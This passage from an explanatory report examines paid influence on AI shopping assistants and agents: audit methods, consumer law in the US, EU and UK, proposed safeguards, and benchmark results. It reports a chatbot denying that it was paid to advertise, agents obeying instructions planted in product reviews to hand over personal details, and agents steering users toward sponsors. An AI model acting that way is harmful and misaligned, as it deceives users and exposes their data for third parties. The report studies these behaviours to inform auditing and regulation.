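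The advertisements that did appear were poorly labelled. Only 9.3% of the 6,499 that the researchers checked carried an explicit sponsored label. The researchers also looked for the advertiser's name, the reason for choosing the advertisement, the commercial relationship and a separation from ordinary results. In 42% of the advertisements, they found neither a sponsored label nor any of these four disclosures. Nearly two thirds of the links hid their destination, often behind a redirect on the operator's own site.

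An affiliate link doesn't prove steering, because an operator can rank products honestly and add the link afterwards. Most of the advertisements whose type the researchers could identify were affiliate links. Only nine servers inserted sponsored items, which could change which items the agent receives and in what order. The order matters because models tend to repeat it, as the experiment with lists of films showed.

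The researchers also repeated requests, sometimes with small changes. The same request returned almost the same advertisements each time, but many of them were different when the request also expressed an intention to buy. The labelling didn't change, so users who were ready to buy got no better disclosure.

Pouryousef and colleagues cite experiments in which agents were less likely to choose an item labelled "Sponsored". That gives operators a reason to leave the label out. The researchers propose giving every paid item a standard field that the user's software could display regardless of what the model writes.

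Their count is a minimum, since they couldn't test nearly 160,000 servers that required a login. They also tested only what the tools returned, not what an agent then told its user. Still, they could see more than an auditor of ChatGPT can, because an auditor can read an MCP server's results before a model rewrites them.

### What an outside audit can't see

Neither Lurie and colleagues' audit of ChatGPT nor Qiu and Mei's review found paid influence inside a major assistant's answers. Qiu and Mei know of no working system whose public documents describe an open auction for space in the generated text. These results are only weak evidence that no such influence exists, because the audit's finding that advertisements are separate from answers concerns page layout, and the review relied on what companies disclose.

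Qiu and Mei define commercial influence as a difference between two probabilities:

influence = (probability that the assistant recommends the product with the commercial arrangement) − (probability without it)

Suppose an assistant recommends headphones R to 30 of every 100 people who ask for a pair to use on a flight. If it would have recommended R to only 10 of them without the arrangement, the arrangement's influence is 20 percentage points; if it would still have recommended R to 30, the influence is zero. An outsider can measure the current rate by asking the question many times, but only the company can directly measure the rate without the arrangement, by switching it off.

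An auditor also can't see the system prompt, the ranking rules or the training, any of which could favour R. Training is especially hard to check because it leaves no instruction to find. NYU Stern's *OpenAI's New Business Model* points out that users can't check for changes made in training without access to the training data or fine-tuning process. Asking the assistant is unreliable too, since the chatbot in Tang and colleagues' experiment denied being paid to advertise.

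Paid placement is only one possible reason why an assistant might mention a brand often. Many ChatGPT users suspect that they have seen paid placements in its responses, according to Schneier on Security. But the training data may also mention the brand often, its maker may write persuasive product descriptions, or the company behind the assistant may favour its own products.

A model's recommendations may also depend on the user's profile. The News International's *AI Chatbots push pricier flights to wealthy users, study finds* (2026) describes 325,000 tests of 13 models by Cisco and Carnegie Mellon researchers, who gave shopping agents fictional user profiles. The flights Claude Opus 4.8 recommended to wealthy profiles cost $198 more on average than those it recommended to poor ones. The researchers tested models rather than deployed shopping services, but their results show that an auditor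 who finds more expensive suggestions in some accounts can't assume that an airline paid for them.

Outside auditors could still test for some forms of influence by putting the same questions to Free accounts with advertisements turned on and to others with them turned off. If ChatGPT named advertisers' products more often when advertisements were on, OpenAI's promise would be in doubt. But the test would miss any influence that came from training, because both groups would get the same skewed answers. Comparing Free accounts with expensive plans would be less informative, because the plans may use different models.

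A better test would be to buy advertisements. An auditor could take 200 small products, advertise a randomly chosen half, and ask ChatGPT for recommendations before and during the campaign. Because the choice is random, it would be good evidence that payment affected the answers if recommendations rose more for the advertised products than for the others. 404 Media has shown that outsiders can buy advertisements for a test, though it examined ad targeting, not ChatGPT's answers. The experiment could detect an automatic link between buying an advertisement and appearing in answers, but not a private agreement with a large advertiser.

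Rufus needs the same kind of test, because the study of 40 Rufus users and their simulated twins didn't vary which products were sponsored. An auditor who already sells on Amazon could vary sponsorship by advertising a random selection of their own products. They would also have to allow for an indirect effect, because an ordinary advertisement can raise a product's sales, and Rufus might then recommend it for being popular.

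## Legal rules and proposed safeguards

An audit showing that Rufus or ChatGPT favoured paid products would not by itself prove that anyone broke the law. Few of the relevant rules mention chatbots, and most belong to general consumer law, which applies to a shop's chatbot in the same way as to its catalogue or sales staff.

### The United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Under the test for deception it set out in 1983, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable people about something likely to affect their choice. The FTC doesn't have to show that the company meant to mislead. In 2015 the agency added that an advertisement can be deceptive because it looks like independent content, even if every claim about the product is true.

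The FTC's Endorsement Guides, revised in 2023, apply this test to paid rankings. In their example, a review website ranks wireless headphones and accepts money from manufacturers for higher places. The Guides treat this as deceptive even if the website never claims to be objective. Disclosing the payments doesn't solve the problem, because the payments determine the order. If the website only earns commission on links and the commission doesn't affect the ranking, disclosure is enough.

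The Guides explain how the FTC reads Section 5, but they don't have the force of law. They are also harder to apply to a shop's own assistant than to a review website, because customers expect a shop to promote its goods. A separate FTC rule, in force since October 2024, carries financial penalties. It prohibits a business from claiming that a website or organisation it controls gives independent opinions on products that include its own. A shop whose agent introduced itself as an independent adviser might break this rule.

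Few rules have been written for chatbots. FTC staff advised in 2023 that people should know when a commercial relationship leads a chatbot to steer them, but this advice isn't binding. Since 2019, California has banned misleading people about a bot's artificial identity in order to sell them something. NYU Stern suggests building on another California law, SB 942, but that law concerns generated images, video and audio. It requires disclosure only that a machine made the content, not who paid for it.

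Linklaters' *Digital commerce redefined* finds no federal law specifically on AI agents. Senator Mark Warner proposed one in June 2026. According to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*, his bill would create a federal registry of trusted agents and hold agents to duties like those of a fiduciary.

### The European Union

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 is the closest European equivalent of Section 5. It bans misleading omissions and misleading statements, including true statements whose overall presentation is deceptive. Hiding a commercial purpose counts as a misleading omission if the purpose isn't clear from the context. Since 2022 the directive's list of practices that are always unfair has included showing search results without disclosing paid advertisements or payments for a higher ranking. The directive defines ranking as the prominence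 a trader gives to products by any technical means, so an agent's first suggestion could count as ranking. It is less certain whether a conversation counts as a "search query".

The AI Act, which regulates AI systems by their risk, has banned some manipulative systems since February 2, 2025. A system falls under the main ban only if it meets all four of these conditions:

- It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
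- Its aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- It leads someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

According to the Act's preamble, the harm can be financial and can build up over time, but ordinary lawful advertising isn't manipulative in itself. Overpaying by $50 for a rucksack almost certainly falls short of the harm the ban requires. The payday lender in Wu and colleagues' tests is a more plausible case, especially because a related ban covers systems that exploit a person's economic situation.

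The Act's transparency duties are much easier to trigger. Since August 2, 2026, developers have had to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The shop's customer therefore learns that her adviser is an AI, but nothing about its commission.

The Digital Services Act (DSA) has stricter rules on advertising, but they apply only to online platforms, which store material that users supply and spread it to the public. Platforms must label each advertisement and say who paid for it. These rules could apply to an assistant built into a marketplace such as Amazon, which is a platform because other sellers post offers there. The outdoor shop sells only its own stock, so it isn't a platform. A general chatbot that writes a private answer for one person is hard to classify. Hogan Lovells concludes that EU digital law covers AI agents only in part, depending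 on how each service works.

The DSA also bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. But as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) points out, this ban excludes practices that the 2005 directive already covers, so it would rarely apply in a case about a shopping assistant.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's proposed *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), published on November 11, would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation that applies directly in all 27 member states. It would keep the existing bans and extend the ban on deceptive interfaces to every trader. In large cross-border cases, the Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

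The proposal also contains rules for shopping agents. The law professor Christoph Busch says in *Digitalregeln*, a collection of expert comments by Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026), that these rules fill a gap, because neither the DSA nor the AI Act regulates agents that buy things. According to Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, a customer using an agent for the first time would have to choose whether to approve every contract, approve only certain kinds, such as those above a set price, or let the agent buy without asking. A further duty to inform customers is meant to stop agents from becoming "double agents".

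The approval settings let people control whether an agent spends their money, but not why it prefers one product to another. The rules also cover only software that can make legally binding decisions, so an agent that suggests a rucksack and leaves the customer to order it would probably not be covered. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) objects in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the proposal as a whole leaves too much of the work to users. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) leave open in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* whether the proposal protects people well enough where AI agents are concerned.

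None of this is law yet, because the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, still have to agree on a text. The act would apply 12 months after entering into force. According to the timetable that Busch and colleagues' publisher cites, the whole act is expected to be binding by 2030 at the latest.

Britain has relied on its existing law. Black's *CMA focus on agentic AI and impact on consumers* reports that the Competition and Markets Authority confirmed in March 2026 that consumer law applies to what AI agents do as it does to other conduct. The regulator can fine companies up to 10% of their global turnover, according to TLT's *Agentic AI*.

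### Who answers for the bot

A Canadian case shows that a company gains little by blaming its chatbot. In 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares. It told him he could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after the trip, and Air Canada refused to pay.

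Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that the chatbot was, in effect, a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 the tribunal rejected this argument and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the website against another.

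The tribunal hears small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts, though its reasoning is hard to fault. But Moffatt could point to a false statement, and an assistant can usually sell a product without making one.

### A truthful sales pitch

Suppose the outdoor shop's customer asks for a good pack for a week's walk, and the agent says, "I'd go with C, because the hip belt takes the weight off your shoulders." It mentions pack A only as "a simpler option". Everything it says is true, but it leaves out that A is $40 cheaper and 0.3 kilograms lighter, and that C's maker pays the shop $15 for each sale. The law may treat this pitch differently from the same pitch for pack B, which the shop favours only because of its own profit margin.

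| Rule | Pitch for C, whose maker pays | Pitch for B, which has a higher margin |
|---|---|---|
| FTC Act, Section 5 | Probably broken if the payment is hidden | Probably not broken |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Probably broken if the payment is hidden | Probably not broken |
| AI Act, ban on manipulation | Harm too small | Harm too small |
| AI Act, transparency | Met if the agent is recognisably an AI | Met if the agent is recognisably an AI |
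| Digital Services Act | Doesn't cover this shop | Doesn't cover this shop |
| Digital Fairness Act (proposed) | Might be broken | Uncertain |

Whether a recommendation is misleading depends heavily on the customer's exact request. If she had asked for the lightest pack, as she did originally, recommending B or C would imply that it was the lightest, which would be misleading under both American and European law, regardless of who paid. With a vaguer request, the shop makes no such claim, and neither American nor European consumer law generally obliges it to recommend the best product.

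The FTC could also call the pitch for B unfair, because small losses to many customers can add up to a substantial injury. But it would have to show that customers couldn't reasonably have avoided the loss, and the shop could answer that its website had listed A's weight and price all along.

The shop could probably fix most of its legal problem with C by labelling it as sponsored. Under the FTC's headphone example, the label might not be enough if the agent also claimed to rank the packs on merit. If it made no such claim, the label would satisfy the law, even though labelling barely changed people's choices in the bookshop experiment.

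Proof is also difficult because the customer can't see the $15 payment. She can't sue under Section 5 either, because only the FTC can enforce it. European consumers can claim compensation or a price reduction for unfair practices, but they too must first find out about the payment. Regulators can demand the shop's records if something makes them suspicious.

### Four tiers of commercial influence

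Qiu and Mei sort commercial influence by what it changes. Their four tiers run from a product name that anyone can see to a change in the user's own tastes:

| Tier | What changes | Example | How an auditor could find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Product advertising | The product the assistant names | It recommends pack C because the maker pays | Look for the product in the answer |
| 2. Content framing | The category or consideration it stresses | It presents comfort as the main issue in choosing a pack | Compare answers with and without the payment |
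| 3. Behavioural redirection | What the user or agent does next | It searches only a shop that pays | Trace what caused the later action |
| 4. Preference shaping | What the user comes to want | It praises one brand for months | Follow users over time |

The second tier can raise sales without changing how the assistant ranks products. Suppose an assistant recommends headphones R in 50% of conversations that focus on noise and 10% of other conversations. If half of conversations focus on noise, it recommends R in 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 30% of all conversations. R's maker then pays to have the assistant bring up noise more often, and the share of conversations that focus on noise rises to 80%. The assistant now recommends R in 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 42% of all conversations, although no single answer contains an advertisement that could be labelled.

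Influence at an early step can also limit the options at every later step. If an agent picks one travel site over another, the user never sees the rejected site's hotels. Qiu and Mei call this total foreclosure and consider it worse than a search engine favouring its own services, because competitors still appear further down the search page.

Under one proposal, commercial influence would be acceptable only if it were ethical and someone could detect it, estimate how much difference it made, and resist or reverse it. The proposal also distinguishes influence by source. Hidden advertising calls for disclosure, a company favouring its own products is a matter for competition law, and persuasive text planted by outsiders is a security problem.

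Qiu and Mei admit that most evidence for the upper three tiers shows only what is feasible. In one experiment they cite, altered web pages made Bing's assistant 2.5 times as likely to recommend a particular camera. Perplexity's sponsored follow-up questions, which it has reportedly dropped, are a rare example from a deployed product. The tiers also overlap. Li's question about comfort and battery life redirects the conversation, but it affects the choice by controlling what the agent learns, which none of the tiers describes well. Still, the taxonomy explains why current law works best on paid mentions, since a regulator can identify a product and a payment much more easily than a factor the agent leaves out.

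### Labels and separate systems

Labelling sponsored products is the cheapest safeguard to implement, and it gives regulators a clear rule to enforce. The bookshop experiment suggests that an agent's sales talk can still persuade users despite the label. Labels are still worth requiring because they give auditors an initial list of sponsored products to examine.

Separating recommendation from selling goes further: the model that writes the advice would have no access to bids, commissions or profit margins, and another system would place advertisements outside its answer. NYU Stern proposes keeping the teams that optimise advertising apart from those that align the model, and banning payment for influence over answers. The operator would lose whatever it could have earned by steering users. Separation should still help users, since sponsored books gained little from being listed first when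 the assistant wasn't told to sell them.

The separation has to cover training and search as well as the system prompt. An agent rewarded for sales can learn which products are profitable without being given their profit margins, and a search tool can rank paid products first before the advising model receives the results. Customers can't check any of this, so the safeguard depends on the operator's honesty or an audit.

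### Neutral comparisons and better questions

An operator could make its agent show a neutral comparison table before any recommendation, listing every suitable product with the same facts about each, such as weight. In tests by Maier and colleagues, sponsored recommendations nearly disappeared when the customer asked for such a table and told the agent to pick the cheapest acceptable flight. Nobody has shown that a table the operator provides by default would work as well.

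Tables take longer to read, and they work better for comparing rucksacks than for comparing novels. A shop that wanted to sell B could also choose columns that favour it, for example by including hip belts and leaving out weight. A fair default therefore needs a rule for choosing columns, such as always showing price and every feature the customer has mentioned.

Checks can also apply earlier, to the agent's questions. Before asking whether comfort or battery life matters more, the headphone agent would have to test whether its question covers the features on which the best candidates differ most. In Li's simulations, a judge model that looked for such omissions caught every one-sided conversation it read. The check requires reliable product data and leads to extra questions, which may annoy customers. It would also have to run on the full catalogue, because a search tool that had already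 removed the quiet headphones would make the one-sided question look reasonable.

### Access for auditors

An auditor with inside access could compare the agent's answers with the commercial arrangement switched on and off. This is the most direct way to measure influence as Qiu and Mei define it, and it works even when no single answer looks suspicious. By conventional statistical standards, about 60 conversations in each condition would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in recommendations from 10% to 30%. Detecting a rise from 10% to 13% would take about 1,800 in each condition, which would still cost little with simulated customers.

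An auditor cannot easily switch off the effects of training. If the operator rewarded the agent for sales, the auditor would need an earlier version of the model or one trained without that reward. Companies will also want to protect their prompts and margins, and real conversations contain private information. The EU's Digital Services Act sets a precedent by requiring the largest platforms and search engines to pay for yearly independent audits and by letting approved researchers request data. Extending these requirements to every small shop would be expensive. Regulators could start with the suppliers, since many shops use agents from the same few.

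The evidence for this safeguard is indirect, and comes mainly from the bookshop experiment, where the researchers knew which books were sponsored.

### Agents that belong to the user

A customer could also have her own agent look for the best rucksack for her. Abdollahpouri, Kretschman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Are We Recommending To?* that delegation works best when people can state their preferences, the result is easy to check and little is at stake. Reordering printer paper meets these conditions, unlike planning a honeymoon. Choosing a rucksack falls in between, because an agent can compare weights but can't test how a hip belt feels.

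*SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 openly available models as personal agents on simulated booking sites. To succeed, an agent had to make the right choice, share no unnecessary data, ask permission where required and report truthfully. Success rates ranged from 2% to 82%. In some tests, the site put a more expensive option at the top and labelled it "Sponsored" and "Best match for you", but this changed few choices. Liu notes that sales cues did far more damage in a similar test called CAVEAT, so the agents' resistance may depend on the test's design.

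Other tricks worked better. When a form asked for two "recommended" details that the service didn't need, the share of test runs in which the agent gave away unnecessary information rose from 2.4% to 58%. When reviews contained instructions asking AI assistants for personal details, the agents complied in 41% of cases. A filter that hid promotional labels, reviews and optional fields, or a checklist of duties in the prompt, raised success by at most nine percentage points on the two models tested. The tasks were solvable, since a simple rule-based program succeeded every time without asking an unnecessary question. However, users' wishes were given to it in a fixed vocabulary, which made its job easier.

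A personal agent therefore replaces the risk of a sales pitch with the risk of a data leak, and it needs a trustworthy owner. OpenAI and Meta both run personal agents and sell advertising. Shops can also block these agents. Amazon obtained a preliminary injunction against Comet, Perplexity's tool that shops on a customer's behalf. Bristows' *Spotlight on agentic AI* reports that an appeals court paused the injunction in March 2026, which let Comet keep operating on Amazon while the case continued.
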